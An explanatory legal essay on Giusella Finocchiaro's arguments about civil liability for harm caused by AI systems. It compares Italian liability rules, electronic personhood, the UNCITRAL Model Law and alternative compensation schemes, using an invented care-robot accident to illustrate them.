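# Giusella Finocchiaro on civil liability for harm caused by AI systems

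## Finocchiaro's approach and the Italian rules that already apply

Giusella Finocchiaro is an Italian legal scholar who writes on how private law should treat computers, electronic signatures, personal data and, since 2018, artificial intelligence (AI). She also writes on civil liability, the rules on when someone must compensate another person for harm. AI makes those rules harder to apply because several firms are usually involved in one system, and sometimes none of them can predict what it will do. Finocchiaro thinks existing law can deal with many of the issues AI raises, but that liability needs a new model.

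The University of Bologna lists Giusella Dolores Finocchiaro as full professor of private law and of internet and AI law. From 2014 to 2022 she chaired the working group on electronic commerce of UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on international trade law. She also headed the commission that the Italian Ministry of Justice appointed to adapt Italian law to the EU's data protection rules. Her interest in contracts made by machines goes back to at least 1997, when she published *I contratti informatici* (Computer Contracts). In 2002 she published an article whose title asked whether contracts concluded by "software agents" were a false legal problem.

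UNCITRAL's Working Group IV took up AI in contracting while Finocchiaro chaired it, and Studio Legale Finocchiaro's *64th Session of the Working Group IV, UNCITRAL* announced her as president of the Vienna session on the subject. The group has since finished that work. By then she was attending as Italy's representative, according to Studio Legale Finocchiaro's *68th Session of the UNCITRAL Electronic Commerce Working Group* (2025).

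### Interpretation before legislation

In *Intelligenza artificiale e responsabilità*, Finocchiaro (2020) supports new legislation on AI, which articles and conferences often call for, only where a lawyer has first tried and failed to solve the problem with existing rules. She argues that legal systems are elastic and that interpretation can update a rule without changing its wording. Her example is Article 2043 of the Italian Civil Code, the general rule on wrongful harm, whose scope has changed considerably through interpretation alone.

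Finocchiaro supports her approach with history. Since the 1960s, Italian lawyers have asked whether computers required new law on software, privacy, electronic documents and online commerce. She finds that lawmakers wrote an entirely new body of rules only for personal data. They amended the copyright statute to cover software and left the Civil Code's contract rules unchanged for online sales.

Her example of what to avoid is a provision on blockchain and smart contracts that the Italian Parliament added to a "simplification" decree in 2019. She writes that it broke the principle that law should not favour a particular technology. It also made the written form of a smart contract depend on an identification procedure that Italy's digital agency still had to define, which slowed the technology down. Italian law already had detailed rules on when an electronic document counts as written.

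Finocchiaro accepts that lawmakers sometimes have to clear up a doubt or fill a gap when interpretation is not enough. She thinks rules on AI should be made at the European level or higher, because the markets and the companies are global.

### Why contract law can stay and liability law cannot

A smart contract is a computer program that carries out an agreement, and sometimes concludes one, when certain conditions occur. In *Il contratto nell'era dell'intelligenza artificiale*, Finocchiaro (2018) analysed such programs using the ordinary steps of making a contract under Italian law: identifying the parties, attributing consent to them, fixing the content, meeting any requirement of form, and performance. Some smart contracts only carry out an agreement made elsewhere, much as a bank transfer carries out an existing account contract. For the others, she saw no need for new legal categories.

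Finocchiaro had the most difficulty with the content of the contract. A buyer who tells a program to purchase at any price between 1 and 10 knows roughly what the contract's terms will be. If the program weighs many variables and also learns, the buyer may not. In her 1997 book, Finocchiaro had attributed the "will" that a program expresses to the program's author. By 2018 she doubted this, because some algorithms learn on their own and reach decisions through causal links that people do not necessarily understand. She suggested that lawyers might instead describe the user as having accepted the risk of contracting through such a system. Under either description, a person has chosen to be bound, and the contract can be valid.

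An accident victim has made no such choice. Finocchiaro does not draw the contrast in these terms, but it helps to explain why, in her view, self-learning programs challenge liability law but not contract law. At the end of the 2018 article, she wrote that fault liability, which arises only if the defendant acted intentionally or carelessly, could no longer be sufficient.

In May 2019, Finocchiaro chaired a session at a workshop in Rome held by UNCITRAL and UNIDROIT, the institute for the unification of private law. The workshop strengthened her view, and her 2020 essay cites its conclusion that liability for AI was one of the few areas where new rules were desirable. The workshop also concluded that, for smart contracts, the existing international instruments needed only interpretation and perhaps some updating of their language.

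In *The regulation of artificial intelligence*, Finocchiaro (2023) applied the same test to the EU's draft AI Act. Lawmakers can write a new framework for a new phenomenon, or do no more than remove legal obstacles to a technology. The European Commission chose the first in 2021, proposing one set of rules for all sectors, with obligations that rise with a system's risk. Finocchiaro objected that fixed risk classes would adapt poorly to later systems and that the paperwork would burden small companies most. She preferred the approach of EU data protection law, under which the organisation that handles the data assesses the risk itself and must demonstrate how it responded. She also found no new instrument in the draft that an affected person could use. Lawmakers had "deferred" a new model of liability, and the Commission's separate 2022 proposal on AI liability dealt only with proof in fault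 claims.

### Results that nobody can predict

Finocchiaro regards only a fairly narrow set of cases as new. She wrote in 2020 that ordinary software that malfunctions raises no new question, since its author or producer is liable under familiar rules and Italian lawyers debated the point in the 1980s. The new case is a program that has some autonomy in its decisions or whose method is not deterministic. She has in mind machine learning with neural networks, where the author, the producer, the seller, the user and anyone else who benefits from the program cannot predict its results.

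In *Responsabilità civile e sistemi “intelligenti”*, Cerea contrasts learning systems with older "symbolic" programs, which manipulate explicit rules and reach results in a way a human observer can follow. A learning system finds statistical relations in data without anyone specifying them. It often performs better, but its results are hard to explain afterwards.

These are separate difficulties for a claimant. If nobody could have predicted the result, it is hard to call anyone careless, and if nobody can explain it, it is hard to show which component went wrong. The unpredictability argument has a limit that Finocchiaro does not discuss. A manufacturer may be unable to predict when a robot will misjudge a corridor but still know that some robots will. Selling one without an emergency stop could therefore be careless even if no one foresaw the particular accident.

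Finocchiaro says only that, in the meantime, a court will apply the rules on civil liability and on producers' liability, "with a necessary effort of interpretation". She does not go through the articles one by one. Other Italian lawyers have done so, and some think such interpretation would make the existing rules mostly sufficient.

### What a claimant must prove

Ruffolo (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence e responsabilità*, shares Finocchiaro's starting point and goes further. He thinks the general rules of the Civil Code can govern most harm from AI when combined with product liability, which makes a manufacturer liable for harm caused by a defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless. He also thinks that each unnecessary new rule risks side effects elsewhere in the legal system, and that new legislation should mostly supply technical standards.

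The table sets out the main routes to liability. The University of Verona reproduces the wording of the three Civil Code articles. The product liability rules come from the Consumer Code as it stood before the EU's 2024 directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026.

| Rule | What the claimant must prove | How the defendant can escape |
|---|---|---|
| Article 2043, general fault | Unjust harm, a causal link, and intent or carelessness | By defeating any one of these points |
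| Article 2050, dangerous activities | Harm, a causal link, and an activity dangerous in itself or through the means used | By proving that it took all suitable measures to avoid the harm |
| Article 2051, things in custody | Harm that the thing caused, and the defendant's custody of it | By proving a chance event |
| Consumer Code, product liability | Harm, a defect, and a causal link between them | Among other ways, by showing that the defect arose later, or that science could not yet have revealed it |

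Lawyers disagree most about Article 2050. Serrao d'Aquino, in *Responsabilità civile e IA*, reports the objection that AI often makes an activity safer by correcting human imprecision. Article 2050 may still apply where the activity is dangerous anyway. Ruffolo finds a further argument in the AI Act, which was still a proposal when he wrote. He reasons that listing certain systems as high-risk more or less amounts to recognising that producing and using them is dangerous. He also holds that a victim can rely on Article 2050 alongside product liability.

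Serrao d'Aquino points out that, under the two stricter articles, the less dangerous use of AI would oddly carry the heavier liability. A company that carries on a dangerous activity avoids liability by proving that it took every suitable measure, while a company that merely keeps a harmless thing must prove chance, which is harder. One proposed solution, which he considers coherent, is to apply Article 2050 where a person directs the machine, however badly, and Article 2051 where the machine acts without anyone directly operating it.

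The courts have not settled whether these articles impose strict liability, meaning liability that does not require intent or carelessness. According to Salanitro (2025), most scholars think they do, while a growing minority see an intermediate form of liability. A careful company would presumably have a better chance of avoiding liability under the minority view.

Several other articles seem relevant because they concern the acts of beings that can act on their own: people who lack capacity, children, employees and animals. A group of experts advising the Italian government in 2019 saw some appeal in the analogy with animals. Ruffolo rejects all four comparisons, and Cerea also rejects those with people. As Serrao d'Aquino notes, an employee is personally liable alongside the employer, but a machine is not.

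Road accidents have their own rule, Article 2054, backed by compulsory insurance. In *Responsabilità civile e self-driving cars*, Erica Palmerini finds the present system not so badly equipped for autonomous vehicles. Most other machines have no comparable regime.

### A care robot injures a visitor

An invented case shows how these rules work. A care company runs a residential home and uses a robot that carries meals and learns its routes from experience. A manufacturer built the robot, and a software developer supplied the learning program. The robot swings round in a corridor and knocks over a visitor, whose medical costs and lost earnings total €100,000. A camera records the collision. Inspectors find no broken part, and the care company followed the manual. None of the three firms predicted the turn or can explain it. The visitor has no contract with any of them.

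Under Article 2043 the visitor carries the whole burden of proof, so she loses on any point she cannot prove. She has to identify a careless act, such as a bad choice of training data, a missing safety test or a warning that staff ignored. The inspectors found none. Serrao d'Aquino, summarising the European Parliament's concerns, writes that opacity can make it extremely costly or impossible to identify the code, input or data behind the harm. Adding defendants does not help much. Iurilli (2025) regards it as unresolved how to single out one responsible party when several elements together produce a result. This claim fails because the visitor cannot prove carelessness, unless she discovers something like an earlier near-miss that the care company failed to report.

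Under product liability, the injured woman would not have to prove carelessness. It covers personal injury, as DLA Piper's *Liability for damages caused by AI* (2023) confirms, and the manufacturer is the obvious defendant. But she must prove a defect, and an unexplained turn by the robot is not in itself a defect. In *Intelligenza artificiale e responsabilità civile*, De Mari Casareto dal Verme (2024) proposes to make this easier by comparing the robot's outward behaviour with that of a model software agent. He also supports a role for presumptions, which let a court treat a fact as proved unless the other side disproves it. If a court followed him, a robot that knocks people over in corridors might well count as defective.

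The manufacturer would then raise its defences, which fit a self-learning machine rather well. It could argue that the robot was safe on delivery and learned the dangerous behaviour in the care home. It could also argue that nobody could have discovered the problem with the knowledge available when the robot went on sale. The claim against the developer may fail even earlier, because the old rules did not make clear whether software on its own was a "product". In 2020 the European Parliament asked the Commission to clarify whether the rules covered digital content and services.

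Article 2050 is hardest for the visitor at the first step, because it applies only if she persuades the court that running this robot among frail people, or producing it, is a dangerous activity. The defendants will reply that carrying soup is not dangerous. If the robot belongs to a high-risk class under the AI Act, Ruffolo's argument helps her. If she succeeds, the missing explanation then hurts the defendants, because a firm that cannot say why the robot turned will struggle to prove that its precautions were suitable.

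Article 2051 is her best chance, at least against the care company. The proposal that Serrao d'Aquino reports would apply this article when a robot moves without anyone operating it, as happened here. The care company kept the robot on its premises, and the camera shows that the robot caused the fall. She does not have to prove why it turned. The company could dispute custody because the manufacturer controls the software through remote updates, or it could call the turn a chance event. The second argument looks weak, since a chance event normally means something external, such as another visitor pushing the robot, and this movement came from the robot's own program.

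The visitor's claim depends heavily on the camera. Sapienza University of Rome's *Responsabilità delle cose in custodia* summarises a case in which a girl was hurt in a fall from a stage and sued the municipality. Witness testimony did not establish how the accident had happened, and Italy's Court of Cassation upheld the dismissal of her claim. If staff had only found the visitor on the floor next to the robot, she could lose for the same reason.

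With the recording she probably wins, and existing law then gives her much of what Finocchiaro wants from a new model. But the care company bears the whole cost, though it probably knew the least of the three firms about how the robot learned. Unless its purchase contract gives it an easier claim, the company would generally have to prove a defect or carelessness to recover any of the €100,000 from the manufacturer or the developer, and its evidence would be the same unexplained turn.

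## Why legal personhood for AI would not compensate victims

In paragraph 59(f) of its *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (16 February 2017), the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving some robots legal personhood. Legal personhood is the capacity to hold rights, duties and assets in one's own name, as people and companies do. Under the proposal, at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots could become "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they cause. The Parliament reasoned that the more autonomous a robot is, the less it resembles a simple tool of its maker, owner or user, and that the traditional rules would not identify who had to pay when a robot made its own decisions.

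The Parliament only asked the Commission to study electronic personhood, as the last of six options and "in the long run". The other five concerned compulsory insurance, compensation funds, limited liability for those who contribute to a fund, and a register linking each robot to its fund. None of these requires a robot to be a person. Under paragraph 56, responsibility must, at least for now, lie with a human and not a robot. An annex on what the Commission's legislative proposal should contain includes insurance and a fund but not electronic personhood.

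Finocchiaro criticised the idea briefly in 2018 and at more length in 2020, when she called it a merely apparent solution.

### From "intelligence" to a legal subject

Finocchiaro starts her 2020 argument with the word "intelligence". People normally attribute intelligence to humans and animals, so when they hear that a program is intelligent, they tend to assume that there is an intelligent being behind it, and then that this being should be a legal subject. She thinks that people discussing AI, including its legal aspects, often make these assumptions without stating them. Films and novels encourage the habit by giving robots names, faces and sensual voices.

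To avoid the assumption, she turns to the mathematician Alan Turing, who in 1950 proposed comparing what a machine does with what a person does. If people call a process intelligent when a human carries it out, they can also call it intelligent when a machine does, without deciding what intelligence is or whether the machine is a subject of any kind. Finocchiaro notes how much the wording matters. One can say that an intelligent robot acted in a certain way, or that software based on an AI application produced a certain result. Both could describe the care home collision, but the first makes the robot sound like a possible defendant.

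Finocchiaro had made a related point about electronic signatures in 2018. She wrote that the word "signature" leads people, almost by instinct, to treat a technical procedure like a handwritten name and to expect the same legal rules for both. She considered that metaphor useful, but she objects to "intelligence" because it leads people to assume the answer to a legal question before anyone has asked it.

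Turing's comparison rebuts a weak argument for personhood but gives no reason to reject personhood itself. A supporter could even use it to argue that if a program negotiates a purchase as well as a human agent does, perhaps the law should treat it as an agent. Finocchiaro's case against personhood therefore depends mostly on what would happen after a court held a program liable.

### Who would pay

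Suppose the care robot were an electronic person and a court ordered it to pay the visitor her €100,000. The robot has no assets, so she would receive nothing. Finocchiaro had already made this point in 2018 against the idea that a program that makes contracts could be its user's legal representative. Compensation would ultimately depend on the representative's assets, and the law can hold the user liable without treating the program as a representative.

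Finocchiaro argued in 2020 that if lawmakers want to reserve money for victims, they can do so directly, without the "complex edifice" of personhood. This is a stronger objection than the program's lack of assets, because a statute could easily provide them.

If a program could be held liable for fault, a court would have to ask whether it had acted intentionally or carelessly. Finocchiaro finds it misleading and ineffective to apply these concepts to a computer application. Under strict liability, she argues, someone would be liable whether or not the program was a person, so personhood would be useless.

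Finocchiaro asserts the point about fault but does little to prove it. Courts can judge carelessness by outward conduct, without examining anyone's state of mind. De Mari Casareto dal Verme's model software agent could give them a similar standard for robots, but he uses it to find a product defective, so the manufacturer pays. So even if a standard of conduct can apply to software, the software does not have to be the defendant.

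Strict liability and personhood are also compatible. Finocchiaro notes that the American lawyer David Vladeck supported strict liability in 2014 while leaning towards full personhood for autonomous applications. She claims only that personhood adds nothing to strict liability.

Her most important objection is that personhood does not settle who should bear the cost. If the robot pays the visitor from a fund, somebody must have put money into it. Lawmakers would have to decide how much the care company, the manufacturer and the software developer each contribute. They could then make those firms pay the visitor directly, in the same proportions, without making the robot a legal person.

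### Why companies are different

Companies are artificial too, and victims can sue them. To answer this comparison, Finocchiaro draws on a 2010 book about metaphors in law by the Italian jurist Francesco Galgano. In Galgano's account, a company is a person only in legal language, and human beings are the only real subjects of rights. He still admires the concept because no paraphrase could replace it. Without it, a lawyer who wanted to say "The company owes its supplier €10,000" would have to explain which people had put in money, who could act for them, and which assets the supplier could claim.

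Finocchiaro says that personhood for AI, by contrast, seems to increase legal complexity. She does not explain why in detail, but the reasons are easy to supply. A company's name stands for relationships among shareholders, directors and creditors. Because a care robot has no shareholders or directors, lawmakers would have to decide who funds it, who defends it in court, and whether it remains the same person after an update or when someone copies its program onto fifty other robots. The three firms, their contracts and their own possible liability would also remain.

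The comparison also shows a limit of her argument, because a company has no assets either until its shareholders provide them. Contracts and special funds might also achieve the same result for many companies, as she says they might for AI. The law recognises companies because it is convenient. It might one day be convenient to recognise programs too, for example if they regularly held money and dealt with thousands of parties. Recognition would make little difference to the visitor, who has no continuing dealings with the robot and needs someone who can pay her once.

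### The case for software agents as legal subjects

Chantal Bomprezzi, in a chapter of *Il diritto digitale* by Palmirani, Sartor and colleagues (2026), traces the debate about legal personhood for AI to the 1990s, when "electronic agents" became common on financial markets. These programs concluded contracts automatically by matching offers to buy and sell on price, date and time. Most lawyers regarded the program as a means of transmitting its user's will and left the user to bear the loss if it malfunctioned.

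In 2002 the journal *Contratto e impresa* published an exchange on legal personhood for software agents. Giovanni Sartor, who works on law and computing, argued for treating them as new subjects of "cyberlaw". Finocchiaro's much shorter article, printed directly after his, asked whether the problem was a false one. Supporters of personhood have since included Ugo Pagallo, who has written a book on the law of robots, and Gunther Teubner, who has discussed electronic agents and animals as new actors in politics and law and later wrote a book on the status of software agents in private law. In her 2020 essay, Finocchiaro cites Sartor's 2002 article and a 2010 article by Pagallo for the proposal to set assets aside for the program. Supporters of personhood had therefore addressed the problem of missing assets long before her essay.

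The case for legal personhood is stronger in a limited form. Lawmakers could give a program the capacity to represent its user, or to hold a fund, without giving it any other right. This status might have uses that Finocchiaro does not consider.

Whether a program is an agent in law or a tool can affect when a contract binds its user. Suppose a purchasing program is instructed to pay no more than €10 for an item but agrees to pay €1,000. If the program were a legal agent, the ordinary rules of agency would usually protect the user from a deal outside its authority. If it is a tool, the user is more likely to be bound. Finocchiaro's 2018 view that the user is liable either way overlooks this difference. UNCITRAL recognised it and rejected the analogy with a sales agent. It said in an early working paper, quoted by Palmirani and colleagues, that rules limiting liability for an agent's faulty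 behaviour could not apply to automated systems.

Ordinary contract law can protect the user in other ways, however. UNCITRAL's *Report of Working Group IV (Electronic Commerce)* (2022) discusses *B2C2 v. Quoine*, a case in which Singapore's Court of Appeal applied the law of mistake to a contract that an automated system had formed. The majority and the minority disagreed about the principles, but neither doubted that there was a valid contract. The court did not have to treat the system as a person to consider whether there had been a mistake. Personhood might also leave the seller worse off. If the €1,000 deal did not bind the user, the seller could claim only against the program, which would again need assets to pay.

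Limited personhood could also cap liability, much as a company protects its shareholders. Suppose the care robot's fund held €40,000. If the robot replaced the three firms as defendant, the visitor would recover only €40,000 of her €100,000. If the firms remained liable for the rest, their liability would not be capped. A cap might encourage firms to build useful robots, but at the victim's expense. A cap does not require personhood either, since the European Parliament listed limited liability for contributing firms as a separate option in 2017. Under paragraph 52 of the same resolution, damages for harm other than property damage should not be restricted merely because a non-human agent caused the harm.

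The better argument for personhood is that it could keep the victim's money safe. If the care company holds a reserve itself and then goes bankrupt, its other creditors may claim the reserve. A fund that belonged to the robot would be separate, and the visitor would have a single defendant. Finocchiaro says that lawmakers can reserve assets without personhood, but she does not explain how they would protect those assets. They would need a separate owner or a special rule against claims by other creditors. But an insurer or a public fund could be that owner, since both can already hold assets and answer claims. The robot would need at most a registration number, as the Parliament suggested in 2017, so that the visitor could find out whom to claim from.

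### What the Parliament and UNCITRAL decided

The Parliament reversed its position within four years. According to Palmirani and colleagues, it ruled out legal personality in point 7 of its resolution of 20 October 2020, which also proposed a liability regime for AI. Bomprezzi's chapter names Finocchiaro and Ruffolo among the critics of the 2017 idea but does not credit either with the change.

UNCITRAL took the same view of contracts in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, a text that states can adopt in their own legislation. The commission adopted it on 11 July 2024, and the UN General Assembly recommended it to states on 4 December 2024. The Model Law is sometimes dated 2025, the year UNCITRAL (2025) published it with a guide.

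Finocchiaro was involved in the preparatory stage of the Model Law. UNCITRAL's working group on electronic commerce first discussed automated contracting in April 2022, in her last year as its chair. She very probably chaired that session, because the sitting chair announced in a letter from UNCITRAL (2022) that they would stay on for it. Drafting of the principles behind the Model Law began at the next session, in Vienna that autumn. Contrary to her law firm's announcement, UNCITRAL's official report lists Alex Ivančo of Czechia, not Finocchiaro, as chair of the Vienna session. It would therefore go too far to say that she wrote the Model Law.

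Its rule on personhood is nevertheless close to her view. Article 7 lets the parties to a contract agree on how to attribute the actions of an automated system. If they have not agreed, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. In its guide, UNCITRAL describes automated systems as tools "with no independent will or legal personality". To identify the user, a court can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its operation, who benefited, the purpose of the contract and the usual practice in the trade. If the care robot ordered 500 meal trays by itself, the order would normally be attributed to the care company.

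Under Article 8, which is optional, the other party cannot rely on an action by the program that the user could not reasonably have expected, if that party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it. In the purchasing example, a seller who realised that €1,000 was a mistake could not enforce the price. This gives the user some of the protection that agency law would have offered, while still treating the program as a tool.

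The Model Law does not decide who compensates the visitor, because it covers only the making and performance of contracts, and she has no contract with any of the firms. According to the guide, attributing an action to a person is ordinarily a preliminary step, and other law then determines whether that person must pay. For an accident, that is the law of civil liability, for which Finocchiaro wanted a new model.

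## Sharing the risk instead of searching for an error

Finocchiaro describes her new model in a few sentences at the end of the 2020 essay. Liability would be strict and collective, with everyone who takes part in the "economic operation" behind an AI system sharing the cost of the harm. She calls this a pure system of risk allocation, in which lawmakers decide in advance who bears the cost, regardless of who made a mistake. She adds that a fund could back the system, as could insurance for the parties who might have to pay.

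Her reason is that looking for the error to decide who pays is very expensive, and not always successful, when a system is not deterministic. The search does help developers improve the program. In the care robot case, inspectors have already looked and found nothing. More experts would cost more money, and the visitor might still lose. Finocchiaro does not list what a claimant would have to prove, but presumably the visitor would need to show only her injury and the recording of the robot knocking her down.

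The essay also does not define who takes part in the economic operation. If the participants are everyone who benefits from the program, they could include even the company that rents out the servers. Finocchiaro also does not say whether the liability model would cover all AI or only the unpredictable systems that she regards as new. If it covered only those, a manufacturer might defend itself by arguing that its robot is deterministic.

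In a footnote to the word "collective", Finocchiaro cites her 1997 book, which discussed the liability of an organisation as a whole for acts carried out by computer. She also cites a 1961 article in which the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi wrote of "enterprise liability", the idea that a business should pay for the accidents its activity causes, much as it pays for wages and materials. The business then includes this cost in its prices, and the victim does not have to find out which employee made the mistake.

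She does not explain the connection further, but her model seems to extend the idea from one enterprise to several independent ones. This creates a difficulty, because three separate firms, unlike Calabresi's single enterprise, must agree on how to divide the cost.

### The objections she raised in 2018

Two years earlier she had been warier of strict liability. Finocchiaro, in *Intelligenza artificiale*, the slides for a 2018 lecture, already called fault liability inadequate, but she listed objections to the alternatives that the European Parliament had raised in 2017:

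- Strict liability for producers could discourage development and lead to an "externalisation of costs", which probably means that producers would pass the costs on to others.
- Strict liability for owners could relieve the production chain of responsibility. It could also hurt vulnerable people, such as elderly or ill people who own care robots.
- Insurers would find the risks difficult to calculate.

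The shared model answers the objection about the production chain best, because the manufacturer and the developer pay along with the owner. It protects vulnerable owners less reliably. Suppose an elderly man's care robot injures his neighbour. He arguably benefits from the robot more than anyone, so a rule based on benefit could give him the largest share of the liability. Lawmakers would have to exclude private users to prevent this, and Finocchiaro does not say that they should.

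Producers would be somewhat better off than if they were solely liable, since each would expect to pay only part of the loss. Whether they could rely on this depends on what happens when another firm cannot pay.

The insurance problem remains and may get worse. An insurer would have to estimate both how often the robot will hurt someone and what share its client will bear. A fund could cope better, because it could start with provisional contributions and adjust them as claims came in. But someone would still have to set the first contributions without much data.

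Finocchiaro also wrote in 2018 that a single set of rules would not suit all robots, and that rules should be introduced in steps according to the robots' autonomy. The 2020 essay does not include such steps.

### What proof of precautions would achieve

In the 2020 essay, Finocchiaro combines risk allocation with accountability, a principle she has also written about in EU data protection law. She writes that whoever gains most from an AI application should take the measures needed to avoid its risks. She then places this duty on the party closest to the risk, which must also show what measures it took.

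The party that gains most from the robot may not be the one closest to the risk. The care company may gain most, because it saves on wages. The developer is probably closest to the risk of a bad turn, because it designed how the robot learns and can change the program remotely. But the care company is closest to another risk, because it decides whether the robot runs during visiting hours. So it may be impossible to identify a single closest party without first establishing what kind of accident this was, which is the inquiry Finocchiaro wants to avoid.

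She also does not say what happens if a firm proves that it took good precautions. If the proof excuses the firm, liability is no longer strict. The rule would resemble Article 2050 on dangerous activities, and the visitor could receive nothing if all three firms had been careful. The parties would also be searching for an error again, in this case a missing precaution.

If the proof only reduces the firm's share, the visitor still receives her €100,000 and the firms argue among themselves about who was more careful. A third possibility is that accountability does not affect compensation and a regulator enforces it with fines.

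Finocchiaro's text fits the second or third reading better. Right after discussing accountability, she repeats that the model should disregard the search for error, which would make little sense if a firm could escape liability by being careful. This is an inference, and a statute would have to settle the point.

### Dividing the €100,000

The essay gives no formula for the shares, though the choice can change who pays the most. In an invented example, if lawmakers divide the loss by benefit, the care company bears 50% because it saves the most money, the manufacturer 30% and the developer 20%. If they divide it by control over the robot's behaviour, the developer bears 50%, the manufacturer, which chose the sensors and the top speed, still bears 30%, and the care company bears 20%.

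The table also shows what happens if the developer is insolvent and uninsured. Each firm owes only its own share unless liability is joint. In that case, the visitor can claim the whole sum from any of them, and the solvent firms then divide the developer's share in proportion to their own.

| Division of the loss | Care company pays | Manufacturer pays | Developer pays | Visitor receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
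| By benefit, all solvent | €50,000 | €30,000 | €20,000 | €100,000 |
| By benefit, developer insolvent, no joint liability | €50,000 | €30,000 | €0 | €80,000 |
| By benefit, developer insolvent, joint liability | €62,500 | €37,500 | €0 | €100,000 |
| By control, all solvent | €20,000 | €30,000 | €50,000 | €100,000 |
| By control, developer insolvent, no joint liability | €20,000 | €30,000 | €0 | €50,000 |
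| By control, developer insolvent, joint liability | €40,000 | €60,000 | €0 | €100,000 |

Without joint liability, the formula for dividing the loss between the firms can cost the visitor half her compensation. Dividing it by control is riskier for her because the largest share falls on a software firm, which may be small and have few assets. With joint liability, she receives full compensation under either formula. But when the loss is divided by control, the manufacturer's bill doubles from €30,000 to €60,000, which revives part of Finocchiaro's 2018 worry about producers.

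Finocchiaro writes that liability should be "collective" and spread over several parties, but this does not settle whether it would be joint. Even without joint liability, the fund or insurance she suggests could protect victims when a firm is insolvent, if it covered that firm's share.

Article 2055 of the Italian Civil Code already makes everyone responsible for the same harm liable to the victim for the full amount. Whoever pays can recover from the others according to the seriousness of their fault and its consequences. If there is doubt, the law presumes they were equally at fault, which would cost each firm about €33,333. This presumption is easy to apply, but the main rule depends on fault, so it would bring the search for an error back into the second stage.

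### One operator instead of several

A simpler arrangement would give the visitor only one party to sue. Andrea Bertolini, who teaches private law, proposes this in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025), a study for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee. He agrees with Finocchiaro that liability should be strict and that the victim should not have to work out what went wrong. But he would apply the rule only to systems that the AI Act treats as high-risk, and he would hold a single "operator" liable, meaning the business that controls the system and profits by offering products or services through it. The operator is usually the last business to deal with the victim.

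The operator could escape liability only by proving force majeure, an extraordinary outside event, although Bertolini would consider another exception for totally reckless victims. After paying, the operator could try to recover the money from other firms in the chain. It could also insure itself and include the premium in its prices. Finocchiaro listed the externalisation of costs as a drawback in her 2018 slides, but Bertolini sees passing them on to customers as part of how the system should work.

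Bertolini's reasons for wanting one defendant are directly relevant to Finocchiaro's model, though he is criticizing a draft regulation that the Parliament proposed in 2020, under which several operators could be jointly liable. He gives the example of a man who has lost both arms, drives with a bionic prosthesis and dies when his car leaves the road. The man may have steered badly, the prosthesis may have misread his nerve signals, or a technician may have serviced it poorly. Bertolini argues that joint liability presupposes that every defendant is at least partly liable, but in this case some of them may have had nothing to do with the accident.

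Bertolini sees one way around the causal objection, which is to make firms liable merely because they control some risk and benefit from the system. Finocchiaro proposes something very similar, so the objection does not defeat her model. Bertolini objects to the cost of this version. Each firm would insure itself against all accidents, including those outside its control, so several premiums would cover the same €100,000. The firms could avoid most of this duplication by paying into one fund or buying one policy together.

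In the care home case, Bertolini's rule would make the care company pay the visitor the full €100,000 if the robot counted as high-risk. He admits that the AI Act leaves considerable doubt about which systems do. The care company could then pursue the manufacturer. Bertolini expects this to work because a business that has paid for many similar accidents can combine them into one lawsuit and has the technical knowledge to win it. A large chain of care homes might be able to do that. A company with a single home, whose only robot made one unexplained turn, could not show a pattern of accidents and would probably bear the whole loss, as it does under existing Italian law.

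In the option Bertolini finally recommends, the "provider", which puts a system on the market under its own name, and the "deployer", which uses it professionally, are both strictly liable, each for its own activity. He thinks the facts will usually show which of them the victim was dealing with. The visitor was dealing with the care company, so the result in her case would be the same. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so the elderly man whose robot injures a neighbour would not be strictly liable under this option.

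### Compensation without a liable firm

Finocchiaro and Bertolini would both make businesses pay for accidents that nobody could have foreseen. Marchisio (2021), in *In support of “no‑fault” civil liability rules for artificial intelligence*, thinks this is a mistake. He argues that liability encourages safety only when the defendant can do something to prevent the harm. If a learning system with no design flaw makes an error, more spending on safety would not have helped, and the prospect of unlimited claims may keep firms out of the market.

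Emiliano Marchisio would release producers and programmers from liability when there is no evidence of carelessness and the system met scientifically validated standards. A fund run by an independent body would compensate the victim. He calls this "no-fault" compensation and distinguishes it from strict liability, under which the firm owes the money. He thinks compulsory insurance would not achieve the same result because insurers would recover the cost from firms through higher premiums. His closest model is the compensation that some countries pay for rare vaccine injuries.

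Marchisio concedes that investment in AI was strong when he wrote and that existing liability rules had not slowed its use in finance. His evidence that liability can threaten an industry comes from US aviation. He reports that litigation almost wiped out part of that industry until Congress limited manufacturers' liability in 1994, and that accidents then fell because aircraft users invested more in safety. The comparison is weaker for the care home, where a visitor walking down a corridor can do very little to make a robot safer.

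A fund would help the visitor because it cannot plead a lack of fault and is unlikely to go bankrupt. But Marchisio accepts that such schemes tend to pay less than courts award. If the fund paid a standard €60,000 for her injuries, she would be worse off than under Finocchiaro's model with an insolvent developer and shares based on benefit. Marchisio also keeps ordinary fault liability for careless firms. Some search for error would therefore remain, because someone would have to check whether the firms had been careless and had met the standards before anyone knew which route applied.

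Marchisio leaves open whether taxpayers or industry would finance the fund. If industry did, the fund would be close to the one Finocchiaro mentions. The main difference would be whether a firm's contribution rises after its robots hurt people.

### Safety and cost

Marchisio's argument about incentives overlooks that a firm can control how much of an activity it carries on, even when it cannot foresee an accident. Li, Faure and Havu (2022), in *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm*, distinguish this from how carefully the firm acts. Under fault liability, a firm that takes proper care does not pay for the accidents that still happen, so it has little reason to limit the activity. Under strict liability it does pay for them, so it may decide to run the robot only at night, when the corridors are empty.

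Li and colleagues would hold developers strictly liable only for risks that were predictable given the state of the art, and operators only for exceptionally dangerous uses, because too heavy a burden mostly curbs useful activities. The care company whose robot carries meals would then pay only if it had been careless. If the turn was unpredictable, the developer would not be strictly liable either, and the visitor might go without compensation. Li and colleagues put deterrence first, while Finocchiaro starts from the victim who cannot find an error.

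Sharing the loss can also weaken the incentive to prevent it. Suppose the manufacturer could prevent an accident costing €100,000 by fitting better sensors for €60,000. It would buy them if it bore the whole loss. If it bore only 30%, it would save just €30,000 and wouldn't buy them unless the other firms contributed. Raising its share to 70% when a precaution was missing would make the sensors worth buying, but the firms would then have to argue about precautions after every accident.

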